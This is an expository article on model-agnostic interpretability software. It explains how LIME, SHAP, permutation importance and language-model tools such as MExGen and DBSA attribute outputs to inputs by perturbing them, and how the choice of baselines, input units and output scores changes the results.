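# Model-agnostic interpretability software: explaining AI models by changing inputs and measuring outputs

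## What these tools do and where they come from

Model-agnostic interpretability software explains how an AI model behaves without looking inside it. The software changes part of an input, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. After enough repetitions, it can rank the parts of the input by influence, plot the output against one of them, or find a small change that produces a different answer. LIME and SHAP are the best-known examples. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, defines "model-agnostic" as treating the model as a black box. The same program can therefore explain a credit scorer, an image classifier or a chatbot.

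These tools treat a model as a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). One run of the model on one input is a query. Features are the parts of the input that the software scores separately, such as the columns of a table, the words or sentences of a text, or the patches of an image. They can differ from the units the model computes with. For example, a text classifier may convert every word into a long vector of numbers, but an explanation can still score the words themselves. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes this freedom as one of the main advantages of explaining a model from the outside.

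### The loop

The software repeats four steps.

1. Change the input. The software alters or removes one or more features. Most models cannot accept a blank, so a stand-in value, the baseline, usually takes the removed feature's place.
2. Query the model on the changed input.
3. Score the output, which means reducing it to a single number, such as a probability, an error or the similarity between two texts.
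4. Summarise the numbers from many queries as an attribution for each feature, a curve or a counterexample.

Permutation importance is one of the oldest of these methods and a simple example of how they work. The software shuffles one column of a data table, so that each row gets another row's value. It then runs the model on the shuffled table, computes the error and reports how much the error has risen.

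Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, found the same basic structure in a range of methods that had looked unrelated because of their notation. The four stages in their title divide the work slightly differently, because they count the choice of data as a stage and have no stage for scoring, since the models they discuss already return numbers. LIME was harder to classify because it fits a second, simpler model to the outputs. They count this fitting as aggregation, which stretches the word but is reasonable, since the fit condenses thousands of outputs into a few coefficients.

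### A loan scorer with three features

A hypothetical model scores loan applications from 0 to 100 on three features: income (I), debt record (D) and postcode (P). One applicant scores 92. The score is 20 when baseline values replace all three features. The value function v(S) is the score when the software keeps only the features in the set S. Three features give eight possible sets.

| Features kept | none | I | D | P | ID | IP | DP | IDP |
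|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 20 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 62 | 30 | 92 |

Two obvious ways to measure a feature's effect are to start from nothing and add only that feature, and to remove it from the full application.

| Feature | Added alone | Removed from the full input |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 − 20 = 30 | 92 − 30 = 62 |
| Debt record | 30 − 20 = 10 | 92 − 62 = 30 |
| Postcode | 20 − 20 = 0 | 92 − 80 = 12 |

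Both figures for postcode are correct, because it adds 12 points when the scorer is also given the income and nothing otherwise. Debt record adds 30 points with income and 10 without it. Such joint effects of features are called interactions. Adding each feature on its own misses them, so the three effects sum to 40, although the score rose by 72. Removing each feature on its own counts each interaction twice, so the effects sum to 104.

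An auditor who tested only postcode would conclude that the scorer doesn't use applicants' addresses. How much postcode matters depends on which comparison the auditor makes.

The same problem can occur with real data. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), which introduced permutation importance, includes a diabetes dataset in which shuffling variable 8 increased the error more than shuffling any other variable except variable 2. Yet a forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) built on variable 2 alone misclassified 29.7% of cases, and adding variable 8 reduced that only to 29.4%. Adding variable 6 instead, which had ranked third, reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. The full forest uses both, so shuffling either one increases its error, but a forest that already has variable 2 gains almost nothing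 from variable 8. These variables are partly redundant, whereas the loan scorer's postcode has an effect only in combination with another input. Breiman's second measurement also retrains the model, so it shows which variables a forest could do without, not how much the original forest relies on them.

### Three choices that fix the question

*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies three choices researchers must make before measuring an input's influence on a model's output, and uses them to classify 26 existing methods.

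These methods differ first in how they remove features. A method may set them to zero, replace them with a default such as grey pixels, or average the model's output over values drawn from data. Formally, the method extends the model f to a function that accepts any subset of the features, equals f when all of them are present, and ignores the values of removed features.

The second is which behaviour of the model the method measures. In the loan table it is the score itself, but it could also be the score's error against whether the applicant later repaid. A feature can push scores up without making them more accurate, and vice versa. Whatever the behaviour, the method produces a number, v(S), for every subset S of the features.

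The third choice is how the method condenses those numbers. The two columns of effects above are two of the summaries on the list. Where N is the set of all features, they are:

- include individual: aᵢ = v({i}) − v(none)
- remove individual: aᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Other methods summarize the values by fitting an additive model, as LIME does, or by computing Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the sets of other features it could join. Some methods return a small set of influential features instead of scores. A few rows from the classification show how these choices combine.

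| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (blanks out image patches) | zeros | one prediction | remove individual |
| Permutation importance | values drawn from the data | error over a dataset | remove individual |
| Univariate predictors | a separate model for each feature | error over a dataset | include individual |
| LIME for images | default values | one prediction | additive model |
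| Kernel SHAP | values drawn from the data | one prediction | Shapley value |

Many of the 26 methods differ from another in just one choice. The choices are also largely interchangeable. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a longer version of the work, mixes them to build more than 60 new methods. A user therefore learns more from a package's settings than from its name. The same paper traces the underlying logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except that some factor is present in one and absent in the other.

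The scheme leaves out some methods that use the loop. The 26 do not include partial dependence curves, which plot the average output as one feature varies across its range, or counterfactual searches, which look for a changed input that produces a different outcome.

### Local and global explanations

The loan table is a local explanation because it concerns one applicant. A global explanation, such as permutation importance, describes the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues warned in the LIME paper that a feature that is very important overall may have no importance in a particular case, and vice versa. For example, postcode might be worth 12 points to this applicant but close to nothing on average.

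Local explanations are often easier to produce than global ones. For example, someone can work out why a sentiment classifier rates "This is not bad" as positive without being able to explain the whole classifier. Averaging local explanations sometimes produces a global one. A partial dependence curve, for instance, is the mean of curves drawn separately for each case. The average can also hide differences between cases, such as when a feature raises the output for half of them and lowers it for the rest.

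Engineers use "local" and "global" slightly differently. In a local analysis, they change one input at a time around a single point and hold the others fixed. In a global analysis, they vary all the inputs together over their whole ranges.

### Levels of access

Which measurements are possible depends on what the model's owner exposes. Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025), in *ICX360*, describe an IBM toolkit for language models and set out the levels:

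- With text only, the user sees the words the model returns and nothing else.
- With text and output probabilities, the user also sees how likely the model considered each token (a word or piece of a word). Software can then detect a shift in the model's preferences even when the wording stays the same.
- With full internals, or white-box access, the user can read the weights, the activations and the gradients.

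The first two levels are both black-box access, and companies often have only this kind of access. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) assumes a typical business arrangement in which companies reach models through managed endpoints or outside APIs, and rules on security, intellectual property or compliance block all access to the models' internals. Of the seven toolkits and methods that Wei and colleagues compared, only SHAP and the one they developed can be used through an API.

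Gradient methods need the third level. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input value changes by a tiny amount, and software can compute it by working backwards through a neural network. IBM's toolkit includes one such method, Token Highlighter, which scores each token of a prompt by the size of the gradient at that token. Covert and colleagues regard gradients as infinitely small perturbations, so gradient methods are closely related to the loop, but the two can give very different answers. If the loan scorer had a hard cut-off at some income, the gradient for income would be zero almost everywhere, yet removing income could still lower the applicant's score by 62 points. For numerical features, which unlike words can be changed by small amounts, software can also approximate a gradient from outside the model by querying it slightly above and slightly below the current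 value and dividing the difference in output by the distance between the two values.

Mechanistic interpretability also requires full access to a model's internals. It studies the computations that lead from input to output, which attributions don't describe. Wei and colleagues leave it out of their toolkit because the toolkit is for explaining outputs in terms of inputs.

Developers also use model-agnostic tools on models whose weights they can read, because reading a billion weights explains little by itself.

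### Two lines of descent

The older ancestor of these tools is sensitivity analysis, the study of how a mathematical model's output depends on its inputs. It has roots in the statistical design of experiments and took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers could run simulations many times (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*). Hydrologists, nuclear-safety engineers and economists all use it. Its purposes include finding inputs with so little influence that modellers can hold them constant, and identifying which new data would reduce uncertainty most (Razavi and colleagues, 2021, *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*). Two of its standard tools date from around 1990: Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs and their combinations, and the Morris method, a screening procedure that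 moves one input at a time and needs relatively few model runs.

In machine learning, these tools go back to Breiman's permutation importance in 2001, and LIME followed in 2016. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum with one number for each feature, and proposed SHAP as the version with the best-justified numbers. In a non-linear model, such as the loan scorer, the effect of a feature depends on which others are already present, so SHAP averages the effect over every order in which the features could be added.

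Scholbeck and colleagues complain that research on interpreting machine-learning models developed with little knowledge of sensitivity analysis and rebuilt some of its results. For example, partial dependence, which machine-learning researchers date to 2001, redevelops an idea from a decomposition that Hoeffding published in 1948. They conclude that interpreting machine-learning models is sensitivity analysis applied to a new kind of system. This is hard to dispute for tools that only query a model, since both fields change inputs and measure outputs. They also apply the claim to methods that read a model's own coefficients, where it fits less well. They acknowledge one practical difference. A simulation of a river rests on physical laws, so an analyst can reasonably feed it almost any combination of inputs, but a trained model has learned from data in which features move together, and an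 unusual combination may test it in a region where it has learned nothing.

Language models are harder to explain this way because their output is text, their inputs can run to many pages, and the same prompt can produce different answers by chance. MExGen, another method in the IBM toolkit, adapts LIME and SHAP to the first two problems by turning output text into numbers and by scoring large passages before smaller ones. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses the third by comparing distributions of outputs instead of single answers. Older versions of LIME for text delete words and often leave broken sentences, while *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write fluent variants. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) attributes outputs to whole sentences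 under strict black-box conditions, and identifies the computation that earlier perturbation methods require as a main obstacle to using them on generated text.

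## Changing the input

Most models need a value for every feature. The loan scorer, for example, cannot run without a postcode. Some tree-based models accept a blank, but they treat it as another value, and its effect depends on which training rows had blanks. Software therefore has to substitute another value for the one it removes, and different substitutes can give different attributions for the same prediction.

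### Four substitutes

Suppose the software keeps the original values x_S of the features in S and removes the other features, R. In practice, the removed values are usually replaced in one of four ways.

- A fixed value: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R). The baseline b might be zero, the feature's average or a grey pixel.
- Marginal replacement: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The software draws the removed features' values X_R from the data, whatever the kept values are, and averages the outputs (E stands for the average).
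- Conditional replacement: v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S]. The average covers only values that occur together with the kept ones.
- Retraining: v(S) = f_S(x_S), where f_S is a new model that developers train on the features in S alone.

Replacing features with fixed values takes one query. For marginal replacement, the software can paste the kept values into 100 rows of a background dataset and query the model 100 times. This is the default in SHAP's code, according to Covert and colleagues. Conditional replacement is harder because few rows, if any, match an applicant's exact income and debt, so the software has to estimate plausible values for the other features, for example by fitting a multivariate normal distribution or a neural network to the data. Retraining for every subset of 20 features would mean training more than a million models.

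Some popular replacements for a feature's value retain information about the original. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring an image patch fails to hide large, smooth objects such as mountains. LIME for tables replaces a category with a different one, so the replacement still depends on the original value.

The choice of a fixed baseline also affects which inputs appear influential. If the baseline for income is the average income, an applicant who earns exactly that gets an attribution of zero for income, even if the scorer gives income a large weight. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that a variable may seem important simply because it is the furthest from its baseline. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) compared two baselines, zero and each sample's own mean, on networks that imitate physical simulations. The choice barely affected the faithfulness scores, but the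 two attribution maps for one sample of fluid flow differed greatly. A good faithfulness score is therefore not enough to justify a baseline, and *OperatorSHAP* recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution.

### A feature the model never reads

Marginal and conditional replacement can give different results even for a trivial model. Let f = x1, so the model ignores x2. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.8, and the input to explain is x1 = x2 = 1.

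| Features kept | none | x1 | x2 | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S), marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| v(S), conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The rows differ only when the software keeps x2 and replaces x1. Marginal replacement draws x1 from all the data, where its mean is 0. Conditional replacement draws x1 from cases in which x2 = 1, where its mean is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The output is 0.8 higher with conditional replacement because x2 carries information about x1.

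Removing x2 from the full input doesn't change the output under either rule. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features could be added, so under conditional replacement x2 gets (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4 and x1 gets 0.6. Under marginal replacement, x2 gets 0 and x1 gets 1. If x1 is also the quantity to predict, retraining would match conditional replacement here, because the best new model that sees only x2 predicts 0.8 times x2.

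### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether conditional or marginal replacement is right. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes both sides. Some researchers, including Janzing and colleagues and Sundararajan and Najmi, object that conditional replacement credits features the model doesn't use. Others, such as Frye and colleagues, object that marginal replacement queries the model on impossible inputs. The two methods agree when the features are independent.

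Chen and colleagues reproduced the first problem with health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but conditional replacement still assigned it importance because it correlates with features the model uses. They suggest this could help detect bias, since a model can depend on a sensitive trait through its correlates even after developers exclude it. They acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis would also find such substitutes.

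"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the right choice depends on the purpose, and gives an experiment for each side. In the first, the researchers trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then set up to ten features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. The marginal ranking was almost certain to do better, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the prediction moves when that feature is set to the average. The experiment does show that marginal values are useful for predicting how this particular model will respond to a changed input.

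The other experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response from them, and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional replacement recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal replacement did, because it shared credit with genes the model had dropped. But marginal replacement also improved when they trained a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. A biologist can therefore get some of the same benefit by training a different model.

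Covert and colleagues favour conditional replacement because, they argue, it is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. That is a good reason to use it for studying what information a feature carries, but an auditor who wants to know what a deployed loan scorer does with a postcode needs marginal replacement. Chen and colleagues likewise consider being true to the model the best choice for most explanations of AI. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to reconcile the two approaches by splitting the attribution into a part from the model and a part from dependence between features. In the example above, x2 would get 0 from the model and 0.4 from the correlation.

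### Impossible inputs

Marginal replacement can create unrealistic inputs. For example, if a hospital's model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men. The model's outputs for these records are extrapolations, and the attribution depends partly on them.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) measured the errors that permuting features causes, using simulations in which the correct ranking was known. Hooker and Mentch generated a quantity from ten features with known coefficients, giving features 1 to 5 the same coefficient. They then trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases and ranked the features by permutation importance. When the features were independent, the ranking was correct for all three kinds of model.

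They then set the correlation between features 1 and 2 to 0.9 without changing the coefficients. The forests and the neural networks now ranked these two above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above feature 9, whose coefficient was 20% larger. The linear models kept the correct order. Shuffling therefore caused the error only when the model was flexible, since a flexible model can behave in almost any way away from the data. More training data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

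A second simulation shows how this happens. The target depended only on x1, but x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, so the training cases lay along a diagonal. Shuffling x2 moves a case off the diagonal into an almost empty corner. There, a decision tree averages training cases from one end of the diagonal or the other, and x2 can affect which end. The prediction changes, so x2 looks important even though it is irrelevant. Neural networks failed differently, because their predictions in the empty corners varied widely between training runs.

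Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing a feature's replacement values conditionally on the other features, or retraining the model with the feature removed or shuffled. These methods ranked the features in the same order. As the correlation between features 1 and 2 grew, the methods gave both features lower scores because either could substitute for the other, so they don't recover the coefficients either.

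The difference also appears in real data. A forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features seemed to rely heavily on temperature under ordinary permutation, but temperature ranked low when the forest was retrained after shuffling. As in Breiman's diabetes example, retraining shows which features a new forest could do without, not which ones the original relies on. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou published the final version of this work in 2021 as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*.

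In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue that methods that shuffle feature values without restriction are flawed. They propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One uses knockoffs, artificial copies of features that preserve the correlations among them.

### Removing words from text

A word has no average value, so software that explains language models needs another way to replace removed text. The simplest is to delete it. MExGen does this by default, replacing the text with an empty string, as Wei and colleagues explain. Deletion often leaves fragments that no one would write. It also shifts the position of every later token and can change how the remaining text divides into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids the shift by leaving the tokens in place and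 blocking the model's attention to them, but this requires access to the model's internals.

Replacing a word with a mask token marks where the word was. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) turns "He is a green hand" into "He is a [MASK] hand" and argues that this removes the meaning of "green" without creating an unfamiliar input. That is plausible for models trained to fill in masked words, but most chatbots were trained to predict the next token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction. Its own model saw masks throughout training and learned to treat them as missing information, whereas ordinary next-token models have no mask token, and padding tokens are just as unfamiliar to them. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did not use masks on next-token models because the outputs became degenerate.

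No standard has emerged for what should replace the removed parts of an input. *DMDIntel* (2026) used whitespace, *DeltaTrace* (2026) used the internal representation of the end-of-text token, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) used padding for words and blurring for parts of images.

A second language model can also fill the gap with words that fit. CELL, the counterfactual method in IBM's toolkit, does this with the models BART or T5. The text stays fluent, but this method is close to conditional replacement and has a similar side effect. If the software removes "fell" from "The film was so dull that I fell asleep", the second model will probably put "fell" back, and the word will seem not to matter. Fluency may also help less than expected. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MExGen, reports no measurable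 benefit from filling gaps with the language model BERT instead of a fixed string.

The last option is to swap a word for a near neighbour. *RIV* (2025) does this to create training data. It compares the token's vector with those of all other tokens in the vocabulary, converts the similarities into probabilities, and uses these to draw a replacement. DBSA, the method of Rauba and colleagues, also uses near neighbours, but to test a model. Replacing "gorgeous" with "beautiful" in a film review keeps the sentence natural but will hardly change the model's rating, even if the rating depended on "gorgeous". Swapping near neighbours therefore measures sensitivity to wording, and deletion is the better test of whether a word mattered at all.

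### How much the replacement matters

Basu and Chakraborty compared two ways of removing tokens, using seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with random words from other texts. They then checked how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size.

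For example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty text. The explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the score to 0.72, so these two preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. They beat 92% of random sets. Replacing the other words with random ones instead lowers the score to 0.61. The same two words then preserve 39% of the signal and beat 68% of random sets.

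Explanations passed the test if they beat at least 55% of random sets. Switching between deletion and substitution changed whether they passed in five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The worst case was Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where its explanations beat 86.4% of random sets under deletion but only 42.6% under substitution, which is worse than chance. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. On short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points in favour of deletion. On long film reviews, substitution mostly gave higher scores, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text.

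These tests kept the explanations the same and changed only how they were checked. When a tool computes its scores by removing words, the choice of replacement affects both the scores and the check. Basu and Chakraborty suggest reporting results for both replacements and treating a large gap between them as uncertainty. MUPPET XAI, a Python library by Ferré, Bachchar and colleagues (2025), makes such comparisons easier by keeping the perturbation step in a separate module that users can swap.

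*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values for tabular data that differed only in what replaced a removed feature. No version was best on every measure. Replacing removed features with zero did best on a deletion test, but the resulting rankings did not match those from versions that draw replacements from data. The researchers also gave the explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases in total. None of the eight versions made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, though explanations made the reviewers more confident.

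Even with the rule fixed, the background data can matter. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that runs with different background samples can give different explanations of the same prediction. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) changed only the background set, ten times per dataset, and found Kernel SHAP the least stable of the methods it compared on time series. *RelShap* (2026), however, considers the effect of the choice negligible as long as the background data has the same distribution as the training data. These findings are compatible because two small samples from the same distribution can still differ. A larger background set should reduce the instability this causes.

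### Choosing the units

The size of the piece the software removes also changes the result. Deleting "not" from "This is not bad" reverses the meaning, so "not" gets a large positive score that it would rarely get elsewhere. If the software removes "not bad" as a single unit, the whole phrase gets the positive score instead. Tokens are even less suitable than words because they can be fragments of words, which is why Wei and colleagues don't count them as interpretable units.

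Removing small units one at a time can also miss redundant information. Suppose two sentences in a paragraph both give the date of a meeting, and a user asks the model for the date. If the software removes one sentence at a time, the answer stays the same and both sentences score zero. If it removes the whole paragraph, the model can no longer find the date. Adding or averaging the sentence scores would not reveal that the paragraph matters.

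MExGen starts with large units of the input and splits only the ones that seem to matter. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used it this way in their experiments on summaries.

1. A language parser divides the document into sentences, and MExGen scores each one.
2. MExGen rescales the scores to lie between −1 and 1 and selects sentences whose score exceeds a threshold in size, such as 1/3 or 0.5 depending on the model. If more than three qualify, it takes the top three.
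3. It splits those sentences into phrases by following their grammatical structure. A branch of the parse tree becomes a phrase if it is short enough (the limit was ten words), and otherwise MExGen divides it further. It then rejoins some fragments, such as a preposition and its object.
4. It scores the new mixture of phrases and whole sentences.

For short question-answering passages, it splits only the top sentence, and splits it into words.

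MExGen saves queries by splitting only some sentences into phrases. Its version of LIME uses about ten queries per unit, so a 20-sentence article takes about 200 queries in the first round. If three sentences are then split into eight phrases each, the second round has 17 sentences and 24 phrases and takes another 410 queries, for a total of about 610. Scoring every phrase from the start would take about 1,600 queries if all 20 sentences had eight phrases. The weakness is that MExGen uses the first-round scores to choose which sentences to split. If it removed sentences only one at a time, the two sentences with the meeting date would both score zero and it would split neither. Its LIME version lowers this risk because some of its queries remove two or three units at once, which can include both sentences.

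Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default for text, which groups tokens automatically. They removed the top-ranked text and measured how far the output score fell, averaged over the first 20% of tokens. MExGen's LIME version scored 14.7 against PartitionSHAP's 10.7 for news summaries by a small model, and 61.2 against 59.4 for question answering. The two methods differ in how they compute scores as well as in their units, so the splitting may not explain all of the difference. Of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56% preferred the finer, mixed units to plain sentences, a difference that could be chance.

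## Scoring the change in the output

After changing an input and querying the model, the software has to turn the new output into a number. Different ways of scoring the output can give different attributions, even when the model, features and baseline stay the same.

### Scores for classifiers

A classifier already returns numbers, but there are several to choose from. Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a film review is positive.

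- The probability is p itself, which stays between 0 and 1.
- The logit is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper or lower limit.
- The loss is −log p if the review really is positive and −log(1 − p) if it is negative. It measures error, so the software needs the correct answer.

Suppose the review is positive, and p is 0.50 with every word removed, 0.90 after the software adds "gorgeous", and 0.99 after it also adds "witty".

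| Word added | Probability | Logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gorgeous" | +0.40 | +2.20 | −0.59 |
| then "witty" | +0.09 | +2.40 | −0.10 |

"Gorgeous" has a larger effect than "witty" on the probability and the loss, but a smaller effect on the logit. "Gorgeous" multiplies the odds by 9. "Witty" then multiplies them by 11, but the probability is already so high that it can't rise much further.

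The scores disagree because the two words start from different probabilities. If the software instead removes one word at a time from the full review, every removal starts from the same probability, so probability and logit scores give the same order for words that push in the same direction. The two scores can still disagree in methods such as SHAP, which average over many sets of kept words.

Logits suit models that add up evidence, such as logistic regression, where each feature has a fixed effect on the logit. Probabilities are easier for users to understand. The loss suits questions about accuracy. For example, if the review's true label were negative, the word "gorgeous" would increase the loss.

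### Scores for generated text

For a language model, which returns text, the software can either measure how likely the original answer is under the changed prompt or generate a new answer and compare it with the original.

MExGen's log-probability score takes the first approach. If the original answer has ℓ tokens y₁ to y_ℓ and x′ is the changed prompt, the score is

(1/ℓ) Σ log p(y_t | x′, y₁ … y_{t−1})

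The software feeds the original answer back to the model and records the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Dividing the score by the answer's length, ℓ, keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. The model doesn't generate a new answer, so the score has no sampling noise, but it describes only one of the answers the model might have given.

This score requires output probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that an API may not be enough if it lists only the few most likely tokens, because changing the prompt can push the original tokens off the list. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also scores prompt tokens from next-token probabilities. It treats the token's position as if any token in the vocabulary could be there, rather than deleting the token, so the prompt's length stays the same.

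With text alone, the software has to compare two answers, usually with the help of another model:

- Word overlap counts shared words and phrases, as the BLEU score does.
- Embedding similarity turns each answer into a vector (an embedding) that represents its meaning, and measures the angle between the vectors.
- BERTScore matches the two answers token by token, using vectors that reflect each token's context.
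- BARTScore measures how likely a second model would be to write the original answer after reading the new one.
- A contradiction score uses a model trained to judge whether one text contradicts another.
- A preference score uses a model trained to predict which of two answers is more helpful.

*CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) defines the contradiction score as p₂ − p₁, where p₂ is the estimated probability that the new answer contradicts the original and p₁ is the probability that the original contradicts itself. Subtracting p₁ corrects for a judge that reports contradictions too often.

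An invented example shows how these scores can disagree. A shop's chatbot writes "You can return the jacket within 30 days." Its prompt says the customer is a member and asks for formal replies. Without the membership sentence, the answer becomes "You can return the jacket within 14 days." Without the style instruction, it becomes "Sure, you have 30 days to send it back." To compare log-probabilities, suppose that removing the membership sentence cuts the probability of "30" in the original answer from 0.90 to 0.01 and doesn't change the probabilities of the other seven words. Suppose also that removing the style instruction halves the probability of all eight words.

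| Score | Membership sentence removed | Style instruction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original words missing from the new answer | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Fall in average log-probability | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New answer contradicts the original | yes | no |

Word overlap and log-probability both rank the style instruction first. Only the contradiction score gives the top rank to the membership sentence, the one an auditor of the returns policy would care about.

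Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked the same pieces of text with several scores and found that log-probability gave clearly different rankings from the text-only scores. They recommend log-probability where it is available, because the text it ranked highest also had large effects when measured with other scores. BERTScore came closest to log-probability on news summaries. However, when 88 practitioners compared the two, 55% to 60% thought BERTScore explained the summaries better, and about 35% chose log-probability. The practitioners couldn't see what the model had used, so they could only judge which explanation looked more convincing.

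The score also affects how sensitive a model seems. CELL searches for a small change to the prompt that moves a score past a threshold. Luss and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B by replacing single words. CELL found such a change for 89% of prompts with the preference score and 58% with the contradiction score. The rates also depend on the thresholds, but an answer can easily become less helpful without contradicting the original.

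### Why a single comparison misleads

Most chatbots sample their answers, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Two runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. If a tool changes an irrelevant word and compares one answer from before the change with one from after, the answers will therefore differ 42% of the time.

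Suppose a different change cuts the share of "yes" answers from 70% to 30%. One answer from before the change and one from after will disagree 58% of the time, so a single comparison is hardly enough to distinguish this large effect from no effect.

Always taking the model's most likely token removes most of the random variation in its answers, but the explanation then covers only one answer, which may not be typical of what users see. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) instead sample many answers to both the original and changed prompts, then test whether the two sets differ by more than chance.

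### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

DBSA, by the same researchers, applies this idea to every token in a prompt. Its tokens are whole words, numbers and punctuation marks.

1. DBSA replaces one token with a near neighbour. Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 for synonyms, which worked better than looking up neighbours with word2vec, an older word-embedding model.
2. It samples a set of answers to the original prompt and another set to the changed prompt.
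3. It converts every answer into an embedding.
4. It compares answers within each set and between the two sets.
5. It computes an effect size, the energy distance, which is large when answers from different sets differ more than answers from the same set.
6. It pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes the distance, 500 times in the published code. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one.
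7. It averages the effect sizes and p-values over the token's neighbours, and over its positions if it occurs more than once.

The energy distance is 2A − B − C, where A is the average distance between an original answer and a new one, B is the average distance among the original answers, and C is the average distance among the new ones. The main text of the paper uses similarities in this formula instead of distances, which reverses the sign. For example, suppose the average similarity is 0.9 within each set of answers and 0.8 between the two sets. Cosine distance is 1 minus similarity, so the energy distance is 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2. With similarities, the same formula gives 2 × 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.2. Larger changes would then give lower numbers, and a test for unusually high values would miss them. The code in the paper's appendix uses cosine distances, so its sign is correct.

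With cosine distance, the code detects only a shift in the average vector. Once every vector is scaled to length 1, 2A − B − C equals the squared distance between the average vectors of the two sets, so two sets with the same average vector score zero, however different their answers are. Rauba and colleagues chose the energy distance partly to detect more than a shift in the average.

Averaging the p-values is also questionable. If three neighbours have p-values of 0.002, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.37, which hides the one replacement that mattered. Reporting each p-value separately would avoid this.

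The method needs many queries. A prompt with 20 tokens and three neighbours for each has 60 changed versions. Drawing 20 answers to each version and 20 to the original takes 61 × 20 = 1,220 queries. The printed algorithm draws new answers to the original prompt for every neighbour, which would raise the total to 2,400. Reusing one set of answers to the original takes fewer queries, but if that set is unusual, it distorts every comparison in the same way.

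### What the DBSA examples show

Rauba and colleagues illustrate DBSA with a contract in which one company pays another $10 million to develop software. "Agreement", "California" and "AI software" had large effects on the model's answers, while "product" and "governed" had small ones. They conclude that the model concentrates on the critical terms.

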